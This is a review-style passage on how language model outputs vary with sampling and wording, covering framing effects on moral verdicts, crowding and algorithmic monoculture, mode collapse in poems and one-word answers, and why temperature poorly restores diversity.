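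Whether this variation matters depends partly on how precise a figure each answer gives. In the paper's worked example, the model advised a 26-year-old who earned $68,810 to invest perhaps 15 to 25% of gross pay. That range is about $6,900 wide, more than twice the median standard deviation for spending. An answer of "20%" is compatible with one of "15 to 25%", but a user who sees only "20%" may think that 15% would be a mistake.

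The topics of the advice may be more stable than the amounts. Across prompts from different people, 84% of responses discussed keeping money readily available, usually as an emergency fund, although only 6% of the respondents had raised the subject. The check did not measure how often a topic recurred when the same person's prompt was repeated, so it can't confirm that every user would get this advice.

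### Variation from chance and variation from wording

If someone gets different advice after rewording a question, the cause may be chance or the new wording. Choukhmane and colleagues found examples of both. Besides repeating prompts, they randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 percentage points in a single year's advice. A user couldn't detect that effect because random differences were several points. Over many users, however, the random differences average out, while the label's effect remains because it shifts women's advice in the same direction each time.

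Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, studied a larger effect of wording. They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with a statement, which said in one version that he should rob the store and in another that he should not. The researchers drew 30 samples of each version at a temperature of 0.7. They also tried two other wordings, which were more complicated and changed more than the word "not".

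A model that agrees that someone should do something should normally disagree that they should not, so its rates of agreement with the two statements should add up to about 100%. Four small open models agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements, so they rejected most statements of both kinds. The study counts disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, so changing the wording from "should" to "should not" raised these models' apparent support from 24% to 77%. Apparent support rose from 25% to 34% for the eight US commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for the four Chinese commercial models. These figures are averages over all the dilemmas, and the change was much larger on some of them. On the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models' apparent support rose from 40% to 98%.

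Every model's answers varied with wording by more than sampling noise would produce, and greedy decoding did not reduce the effect in the seven models the researchers retested. Reasoning seemed to reduce it. Grok 4.1's support varied by 20 percentage points across the four wordings when it reasoned first and by 47 points when it didn't.

The agree-or-disagree format exaggerates the problem, however. Someone can reject "he should not do it" because they think the action is allowed, without thinking that he ought to do it. Two trained annotators read 198 responses, of which the scoring had counted 102 as support for the action. By their final labels, 39 of those 102 did not support it, including 25 in which the model's explanation opposed it. Based on these labels, and adjusted for how the researchers chose the sample, support was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a much smaller difference.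 The model also had to give its decision before its explanation, which left little room to think first. The study is therefore stronger evidence about forced verdicts than about the longer advice that most users receive.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested written answers as well as multiple choice. They swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the policy question the same, and ran each prompt five times. The table shows how often changing the terms reversed the side a model supported, and how often repeated answers to the same prompt fell on both sides. The repetition figures are averages of the published rates for seven open models.

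| Format | Reversed by a change of terms | On both sides across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 24.0% | 3.3% |
| Written answer | 9.8% | 3.8% |

Rewording a question changed answers more often than rerunning it did, in both multiple-choice and written formats, even though five runs offer several opportunities to differ. The figure for written answers is less certain because it ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model judges them. Newer commercial models varied widely on multiple-choice questions. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs when the terms changed, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in no more than 0.9%. The paired terms aren't exact synonyms, so some of the changes may be responses to their different implications.

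Rewrites that avoid loaded terms produce smaller shifts. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) changed only the grammar of policy statements, for example from active to passive. These rewrites typically moved two Gemma models by 0.5 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points when the same statement was sampled again. The language of the question matters too. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political topics. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where a model placed the neutral position, and the choice of model for 12%.

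Majority voting or a lower temperature can reduce random variation, but neither removes the influence of wording. A developer also has to compare the answers to different phrasings of the same question.

### Teaching a model to cover several views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains small models to present several perspectives without a special prompt. During training, the model writes several responses to a question, each with a list of perspectives and a summary. A program matches the perspectives one-to-one with a reference list. A response earns a higher reward if it covers more of that list and doesn't repeat itself.

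The researchers then measured how well responses to 2,000 test questions covered the reference perspectives. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.6 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The training clearly taught the model to cover more of the reference perspectives, but it is less certain that the model would give users a fair picture of public opinion, because a language model wrote the original perspectives and people only reviewed them. The reward also doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, and it doesn't penalize an extra perspective that hardly anyone holds, so it could encourage false balance.

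*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts to estimate how opinion divides in a country. For each survey question, the method builds demographic groups from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. One model writes several perspectives for each group, and a second estimates how someone with each perspective would answer. The method then averages the estimates. It needs no survey answers for training.

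The researchers compared the estimates with real surveys covering 131 countries, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With Qwen3-14B, the average distance was 0.408 when they only told the model the country and 0.276 with their method. With base-2 logarithms, 0.276 is about the distance between a 60/40 split and a 28/72 split, so an estimate with that error could get the majority wrong. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size. Errors were larger for the groups with more weight, so the method doesn't yet represent those groups well.

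An assistant could include the estimated split of views in every response instead of sampling its advice from such an estimate. This would address the false balance in a plain list of views. For now, it should use a real survey if one exists.

### Keeping the stance and options stable

On most contested questions, the assistant should take the same stance and list the same main options in every sample, but its examples and emphasis may differ. The right stance depends on the question. On a political issue, it may be to explain the main positions without endorsing one. A doctor who must decide today whether to transfuse a patient needs a recommendation and needs to know how strong it is. Every response might lean toward transfusion because the patient's hemoglobin is below the usual threshold, but add that waiting is defensible because the extra fluid could strain the heart. One response could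 then say more about how slowly to give the blood, and another about which tests to repeat.

The advice may still need to change if the patient's hemoglobin falls further, or if a parent explains that their child studies only for rewards, but not because the user wrote "should not" instead of "should".

The strongest objection is that emphasis can change what people do. Suppose two responses recommend transfusion with equal confidence and list the same alternatives, but one begins with a patient who became breathless from too much fluid and the other with a patient whose heart suffered from a lack of blood. These openings may lead doctors to different decisions. If emphasis varies at random, the effective recommendation may therefore vary too, even though a test that compares only stated recommendations would show perfect agreement.

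A developer could require each response to give the best reason for every option and similar space to options with similar support, then let the examples vary within those limits. Some choices remain, such as which option comes first. Randomizing the order avoids favoring the same option for everyone, but each user still sees only one order. Fixing the emphasis would treat users alike but give them all the same slant. For a decision such as a transfusion, a fixed emphasis is probably better, because a consistent slant, like a consistent wrongful refusal, is easier to find and correct. For advice about paying for grades, varied examples are unlikely to do much harm.

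## When many people get the same advice

Advice that is best for one person, such as a tip about a small restaurant, can turn out badly when everyone receives it. People may crowd into the same place, compete for the same thing, or all make the same mistake. If many organizations judge applicants with the same system, the same people may be rejected by all of them.

### Crowding

The standard model of crowding is the minority game. In each round, an odd number of players simultaneously choose one of two sides. Everyone on the less crowded side gains a point, and everyone else loses one. A good rule for choosing sides stops working once too many players follow it, because they become the majority.

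Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, calculated how many players can share a good rule before it fails. Their formula uses two quantities. Ordinary players are slightly predictable and choose a certain side with probability ½ + ε (epsilon). Players with a better model choose the opposite side with probability *q*. The better model stops paying off when the share of players who use it reaches

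threshold share = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, and 1,000 tourists are choosing between a north beach and a south beach. Tourists without an assistant go north 60% of the time, and those with one go south 80% of the time. If 100 tourists have the assistant, 560 people go north and 440 go south, so most of its users are on the quieter beach. If 250 have it, each beach gets 500 people. If 500 have it, 400 people go north and 600 go south, so most of its users are on the busier beach.

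On average, each tourist without the assistant adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the north beach's lead, and each user subtracts 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The beaches are equally full when 0.2 times the share of non-users equals 0.6 times the share of users, which happens when 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of tourists use the assistant. In a large population, users gain an average of 0.6 points per round below this threshold and lose an average of 0.6 above it. The threshold is lower for a more reliable model, falling to 20% when *q* is 0.9.

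Randomness raises the threshold. If half of the users' choices become coin flips, each user subtracts only 0.3 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.2/0.5, or 40%. The average gain below the threshold also falls to 0.3. Any fixed rate of coin flips only delays the reversal, so the rate has to rise with the number of users:

| Share of people with the assistant | Share of their choices that must be coin flips | Highest average gain per round |
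|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 92% | 0.05 |

The right amount of randomness therefore depends on how many people follow the advice, and a fixed temperature doesn't adjust to that number.

Chong and colleagues also ran the game with 11 AI agents, in different mixtures of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at temperature 1. Each agent received the last three winning sides and its own record. In a second version, it also received a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. The table shows how many more points per round the Pro agents scored than the Flash-Lite agents.

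| Pro agents out of 11 | Without a random number | With a random number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

Without the random number, the advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%. The formula predicts 14% from the agents' measured behavior, though with a range of 7 to 25%. The Pro agents' choices were correlated even at temperature 1 (0.22 to 0.25 in the mixed groups), so ordinary sampling did not make the copies independent. The random number lowered this correlation in the groups of two and six, but the agents seldom used it to choose sides at random. If Pro had picked one side for numbers below 0.5 and the other for numbers above, its choices would have matched that rule every time. They matched it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

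The experiment had only one to three runs per setting, and the +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13. Six Pro agents are a majority of the 11 players, so they lose whenever they all choose the same side. Their heavy losses are good evidence that they chose alike, but weak evidence that Pro could predict the other players.

Real advice can cause crowding too. In New York City, students rank their choices from more than 900 high school programs, and a central algorithm assigns places. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, simulated recommending nearby, high-performing programs to every student in the target schools who had at least a 99% predicted chance of admission. When many students followed the advice, acceptance rates fell sharply, and students with the fewest good programs nearby fared worst.

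The researchers' alternative limits how many students receive each recommendation. In a randomized trial, 16.4% of the 444 students who got personalized lists applied to a recommended program. Among the 822 students who got no list, 10.5% applied to a program the method would have recommended to them. No recommended program rejected a student who got a list, but only about 73 of those students applied to one, too few to cause much crowding in a city that size. The evidence that the limits work on a large scale therefore comes from simulations.

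Limiting how many people get each recommendation works better than choosing at random for each person. Suppose 100 people ask for a café, and ten equally good cafés have ten free seats each. If an assistant sends everyone to the same café, 90 people find no seat. If it picks a café at random for each person, about 12 find no seat, because some cafés get more than ten visitors by chance. If it keeps count and sends ten people to each café, everyone finds a seat.

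### Shared mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a tax deadline, and any adviser or AI model they ask has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If they consult 1,000 independent advisers, about 50 people will miss the deadline. If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody misses it and a 5% chance that everybody does. The average is 50 either way, but the shared mistake is worse if the tax office can handle 50 late returns but not 1,000. Sampling varied answers from the model wouldn't make its errors as independent as those of 1,000 advisers, because models often repeat the same error in every sample.

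*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that is available to both. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm has to hire the next person on the list the first firm used, whereas its own ranking would give it a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

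However accurate two firms' own rankings of job candidates are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither used it. This result holds under two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either ranking must be better on average than the person ranked second on it. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking.

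In a small example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Both follow the Mallows model, a standard assumption that rankings with more pairs in the wrong order are less likely. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
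|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 2.242 | 2.229 |
| The shared ranking | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The shared ranking is better for a firm in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 2.236 each. If both had used their own rankings, they would have got 2.242 each, so the loss is only about 0.3%.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that such losses are usually serious. Separate rankings are rarely independent, because people share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. A single system can also pool the information from many rankings. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired best when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all shared an estimate based on one firm's worth of information. For an assistant, this suggests combining several sources into one better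 answer instead of giving different users different answers.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that people who all follow the same advice may never discover something better. If the first few diners have a bad meal at an excellent restaurant, an assistant that learns from their reviews may stop recommending it, and nobody finds out that those meals were unusual. In a simulation with two options and 1,000 people, separate groups that didn't share their experiences collectively identified the better option more often than one group that shared everything. But a little randomness, or some variety in people's tastes, is often enough to prevent this.

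### Uniform, randomized and personalized advice

If uniform advice makes people too alike, a system can randomize its recommendations or adapt them to each person. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) compared these approaches in a simulation of 100 researchers. Each researcher's strategy consisted of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular method or animal model, and an AI tool could advise on ten of them. In the main runs, the value of each decision depended on nine others. Researchers could also experiment on their own or copy a successful colleague.

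| Type of advice | What the tool recommended | When it improved the final results |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The ten decisions of the most successful researcher | When those ten depended little on the other ten and researchers didn't use the tool too often |
| Randomized | The ten decisions of a researcher picked at random from the top 10% | When those ten depended little on the other ten, even with heavier use |
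| Personalized | The one change that would most improve the user's own strategy | In a much wider range of conditions |

Uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. It often produced quick gains, but the community then settled on a mediocre strategy too early. Randomizing the advice slowed this down, but it didn't help when a method that suited one researcher's project failed in another's. Personalized advice, which took the rest of the project into account, preserved or slightly increased variety at lower rates of use. Randomized advice did slightly better than personalized advice only when the decisions it covered were completely independent of the project's other decisions.

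The personalized tool also differed from the others because it changed one decision at a time. To check whether this explained its success, the researchers tested a version that copied all ten decisions from the colleague whose choices would work best for the user. This version also did much better than uniform advice, so fitting the advice to the user's circumstances mattered in itself.

The simulation's assumptions favor personalization, however. The tool had every detail of the user's project and the exact benefit of each change, and researchers instantly recognized bad advice. An assistant that guesses a user's circumstances from two sentences has neither advantage.

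### Excluding the same people

If three lenders each wrongly turn down 10% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly turn down the same person only 0.1% of the time. If they use the same model, that rises to 10%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization. It measures the effect by dividing the actual rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected from independent mistakes, which gives 100 in this example. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes. Building models on a shared foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects.

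Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned about many organizations making mistakes on the same people. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on this concern and proposes lotteries. It starts from the philosopher John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have a smaller chance rather than none. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim. Predictions are also uncertain, so the apparent difference may not be real.

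A lottery seems much less fair if one person has a 99% chance of survival and the other has a 1% chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore suggest a partial lottery. With 200 applicants for 50 places, for example, the 25 strongest would get places automatically, and the next 50 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 25. In one simulation, a partial lottery that lowered the expected benefit by about 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers. The researchers reject lotteries in criminal trials, where each defendant deserves a judgment on the facts and isn't competing with other defendants.

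Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed if the number of jobs is fixed. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one person is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. A candidate whom every firm ranks second can still be left out if each firm has a different favorite.

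They also question the argument from fairness. Perhaps a candidate with a stronger claim should simply get the job. Even if fair chances would be 90% and 10%, giving that candidate the job is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

The two sides are partly counting different outcomes, interviews and jobs. Several firms can interview the same person, so randomizing interviews can increase the number of people who get at least one. But a person normally takes only one job, so randomizing hires mostly changes who is left out. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an extra interview is worth much if it doesn't lead to a job.

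Jain, Creel and Wilson note that schools have used lotteries to admit students and hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. But their case rests on moral argument and simulations, and they don't measure whether rejected applicants would accept the result. Some might well object to losing by chance, especially because a lottery gives them no reason they could challenge or act on.

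### Do these arguments apply to a chatbot?

Most of what people ask a chatbot for isn't scarce. Ten thousand people can learn the right dose of a painkiller without any of them getting less of the information. A lottery makes sense when there are too few kidneys for the patients who need them, but an assistant can give every user its best advice, so randomly giving some users worse advice would be no fairer.

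The arguments apply directly when an employer uses a language model to screen applications, and they also apply when a chatbot's recommendations decide who gets customers. Suppose a town has five equally good bakeries, and an assistant names the same one to everyone who asks. The users lose nothing unless the bakery gets crowded, but the other four bakeries lose business for no good reason. Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs is weaker here, because one bakery can take customers that five could have shared. They concede something similar about film awards, since every jury can honor the same actor.

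An assistant can't tell from a single conversation that many people are getting the same advice. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude is in an "unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people. A lie that seems justified in one conversation could therefore damage trust in all the others. This is a reason for every copy of the model to be honest in the same way, but copies that all recommend the same bakery may need to vary their answers.

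The constitution also explains that Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines because the company can see patterns across many conversations that a single one may not reveal. Its examples include medical advice and cybersecurity, but the same reasoning would support a guideline on recommendations that cause crowding.

### Chance or circumstances

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes deliberate, controlled randomness from uncontrolled arbitrariness. Ordinary sampling is closer to uncontrolled arbitrariness. A model might name the five bakeries in 80%, 10%, 5%, 4% and 1% of samples because some appeared more often in its training data, not because they are better or have more space. Raising the temperature would even out these percentages somewhat but also make the model more likely to name a bad bakery or one that has closed.

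Varying the answer with the user's circumstances is usually better than varying it at random. If an assistant recommends the nearest good bakery, customers spread across the town's five bakeries, and each user gets a recommendation that suits them and a reason they can check. Two people on the same street get the same answer, as does one person who asks twice. The answer entropy for each prompt can therefore be zero even though answers differ across users.

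Advice based on people's circumstances can still send many of them to the same place. If thousands of festival visitors in the same square ask for a bakery, the nearest one will be the same for all of them. The assistant could list several bakeries, but many people may choose the first. A system that tracks how often it has recommended each bakery can direct later visitors elsewhere. Without such a count, the assistant could choose at random, with equal probability, among bakeries it has already judged equally suitable.

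## Creative work and requests for a random choice

A poem, a plot or a name for a dog can be good in many ways, yet models keep returning to a few answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Users rarely notice it without comparing many responses, because a single poem looks original and the wording changes between samples.

### The same words, images and titles

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination, and gave all 70,680 prompts to each of the 16 open models.

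Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Some wording was specific to one family of models. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%, and Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Models from different families also produced similar wording. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 began with "Cold stone walls confine" and Llama 3.2 with "Cold steel walls confine". The prompts didn't ask for titles, but fourteen models used the title "The Weaver's Thread", which appeared on 953 poems.

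The models can use many more words than they usually do. Each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50% of its rhymes, depending on the model. In a collection of 1,442 published poems by people, the top 1% made up 12%. The real gap between models and people is probably smaller, because published poets are likely to have more varied vocabularies than most people, and because most rhyming pairs in a small collection appear only once or twice, which lowers the share of the top 1%.

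Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, found similar repetition with the Divergent Association Task, a creativity test that asks for ten words as unrelated in meaning as possible. Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters each gave at least 120 valid answers at each of three temperatures from 0.9 to 1.2. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of the tokens it generated, so a typical answer contained two or three of them. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families. The test measures variety within a single answer, so a model could score very well by giving every user the same ten unrelated words.

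One-word answers make the repetition easy to count. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", normally eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" made up 95% of those for a tool. When the prompt allowed any word, 46% of answers were "serendipity". Asking for something unusual mostly replaced one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

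People also favor certain answers, but less strongly than models do. Parikh compared the models with surveys of people's first answers in 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 36% of people's answers and 69% of the models'. In the 14 categories with complete data, the effective number of answers was 8.9 for people and 2.2 for models, counting each model's most frequent answer once. The comparison is approximate because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. A more varied group of people would probably widen the gap.

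### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the research on longer responses uses Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,000 open-ended requests from real users that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Artificial Hivemind*. In their best-known example, they had 25 models each respond 50 times to "Write a metaphor involving time" and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

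Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this using responses from 43 other models that Jiang and colleagues had collected. A language model labelled the image in each response. The responses were concentrated, but on one dominant image rather than two. About 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many other rare images.

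Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study compared embeddings and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But responses to the same prompt can share a topic, length and style even when their ideas differ, as when one uses a river metaphor and another a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically had a similarity of about 0.7, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts, and that 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, using a sampling method intended to increase variety. So responses do converge, but much of their measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

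A human baseline would help, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Beyond One Output* (2026) also reports substantial repetition on NoveltyBench, another set of open-ended prompts, both within single models and across different ones. Parikh adds that larger models were often less diverse on these prompts than smaller ones from the same family.

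Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered 100 Infinity-Chat prompts and took the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe. The researchers measured the distance between responses from different companies' models, where a lower number means more similar responses:

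| Prompts | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 |
| Infinity-Chat | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 |

The downward trend persisted in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different selections of models. However, each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether individual models repeat themselves more than they used to. Embeddings also reflect format, so if most models now write lists of similar length, their responses will look more alike even when the ideas differ.

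Parikh asked models for one-word answers, which avoids the problem of format, and found a less consistent trend. Newer models gave more conventional answers in four of the six major model lines. Claude models became more conventional at first, but several from the fifth generation gave the common answers less often. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing models of similar size.

The repetition seems to have only a modest effect on what people create with AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. The loss was larger when the task tightly limited what people could propose. The effect may be small because people reject or rewrite many of the suggestions they receive.

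### Where the repetition comes from

One explanation is that raters prefer familiar text. During post-training, developers often ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. If raters tend to pick the more familiar of two good metaphors, the assistant learns to write familiar ones. Parikh reports that Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and language-model judges prefer the most common outputs. This is direct evidence only about automated judges, but it suggests that people have the same preference, since reward models learn from people's choices.

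A second explanation is that maximizing a reward doesn't protect variety. If a river metaphor and a thief metaphor earn the same reward, a model that always writes about rivers scores as well as one that alternates. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With this penalty, the ideal probability of answer *a* is

*p(a)* = *p₀(a)* × exp(*r(a)*/β) / *Z*

where *p₀(a)* is its probability in the starting model, *r(a)* is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. When two answers earn equal rewards, their ratio stays the same. If the starting model wrote about rivers 12 times as often as thieves, the trained model should too. But small differences in reward have large effects. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.3, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies their ratio by e³, or about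 20, so a 50/50 split becomes roughly 95/5. Parikh cites work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that common settings for this kind of training aim for a distribution with a single peak.

However, much of the repetition appears before training uses any rewards. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled two families of open models after each stage of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations. Responses to most Infinity-Chat prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7 after this stage, and later stages raised it only slightly. A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence on its own, since different ideas can reach it too, but Parikh found the same pattern with one-word answers from OLMo 3.1 32B:

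| Stage | Answers matching the most common one across the 105 models | Average answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 23% | 3.19 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 1.35 |
| After training on preferences | 58% | 1.15 |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 1.09 |

Part of the first drop in entropy comes from learning to answer questions at all, because a pretrained model only continues text. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the most popular answers. The most common answer ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning. The preference existed before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the model produce the preferred answer more often.

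Fortier and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors covered the five topics they planned to test or used the images they expected for those topics. The model still favored one image for each of four topics. The researchers then added one unusual metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt this metaphor and compared time to a river in 48% of samples. It learned an unusual metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies. When the added example instead used the image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of samples, depending on the topic.

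Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a model's favorite answers but not introduce them. That seems too strong. In Parikh's test, the pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word, but after fine-tuning it was the model's most common choice, at 14%. Later training cut this to 2%. Training after pretraining also made a large difference in two DeepSeek models. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2, which was trained further from V3-0324 rather than from scratch, did so in seven. Pretraining seems to supply many of the favorites, and later training strongly affects how often the model uses them.

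### Why temperature is a poor remedy

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it can't distinguish between an original idea and a mistake. Suppose a model is writing a metaphor about time. At the point where it chooses an image, "river" has a probability of 98% and another good image has 2%. Elsewhere, it chooses between two equally suitable phrasings with probabilities of 70% and 30%. At a typical step, 10,000 tokens that would make no sense share a total probability of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the effects of temperature follow from the formula for it:

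| Temperature | Less common phrasing | Image other than a river | Nonsensical token at a typical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 33% | 4% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 7% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 12.5% | 76% |

The phrasing varies at every temperature, but the image hardly changes until the text is unreadable. Each nonsensical token is extremely unlikely at first, but there are thousands of them, and a high temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor. Top-p sampling can remove these tokens, but it can also remove the new idea. At temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9, it would keep only "river".

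Experiments with older models are consistent with this. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) asked ten open models which colors they associated with words and which concepts were most alike. Raising the temperature or prompting the models with descriptions of different people did not make the answers as varied as those of real people, and often produced incoherent text.

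Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared reviews of 742 books by people and by models. The Llama 2 chat model's reviews of most books were strongly positive on average, while people's average opinions ranged from very negative to very positive. The researchers tried temperatures of up to 1.5, several top-p settings, prompts that assigned the model a persona, and a temperature that started at 10 and fell to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. None of these methods was enough to restore the missing range of opinion.

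### Coin tosses and stated odds

A story can be unoriginal but well written, so it's hard to say exactly how much stories should vary. A request for a coin toss is a cleaner test, because the right distribution is known and no answer is better than another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, sent GPT-4o several such requests, 200 times each at temperature 1:

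| Request | Most common answer | Its share | Share if the choice were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Heads | 85% | 50% |
| Pick a whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Pick a whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Pick a letter | G | 47% | 4% |

When told not to pick 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of samples. Models from five other families also picked certain numbers more often than others.

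GPT-4o did no better when the prompt stated the probabilities. When told to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times. With the percentages swapped, it switched to B. The model was evidently using the instruction to find the likelier answer rather than to vary its choice.

The same model could describe the distribution almost perfectly. Jang and colleagues measured errors with the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions identical. For example, a model that should answer A 70% of the time but always answers A has an error of 0.30. They tested eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, and the average error across five tasks was at least 0.43 for each. It fell to 0.03 when the model listed the probabilities, or a whole set of example outcomes, in a single response.

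Opinion surveys are a harder test than repeating odds given in the prompt. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American polls. It was more accurate when it estimated the distribution of answers directly than when it answered each question as 100 different people. The average error was 0.22 for the direct estimates and 0.46 for the distributions built from individual answers.

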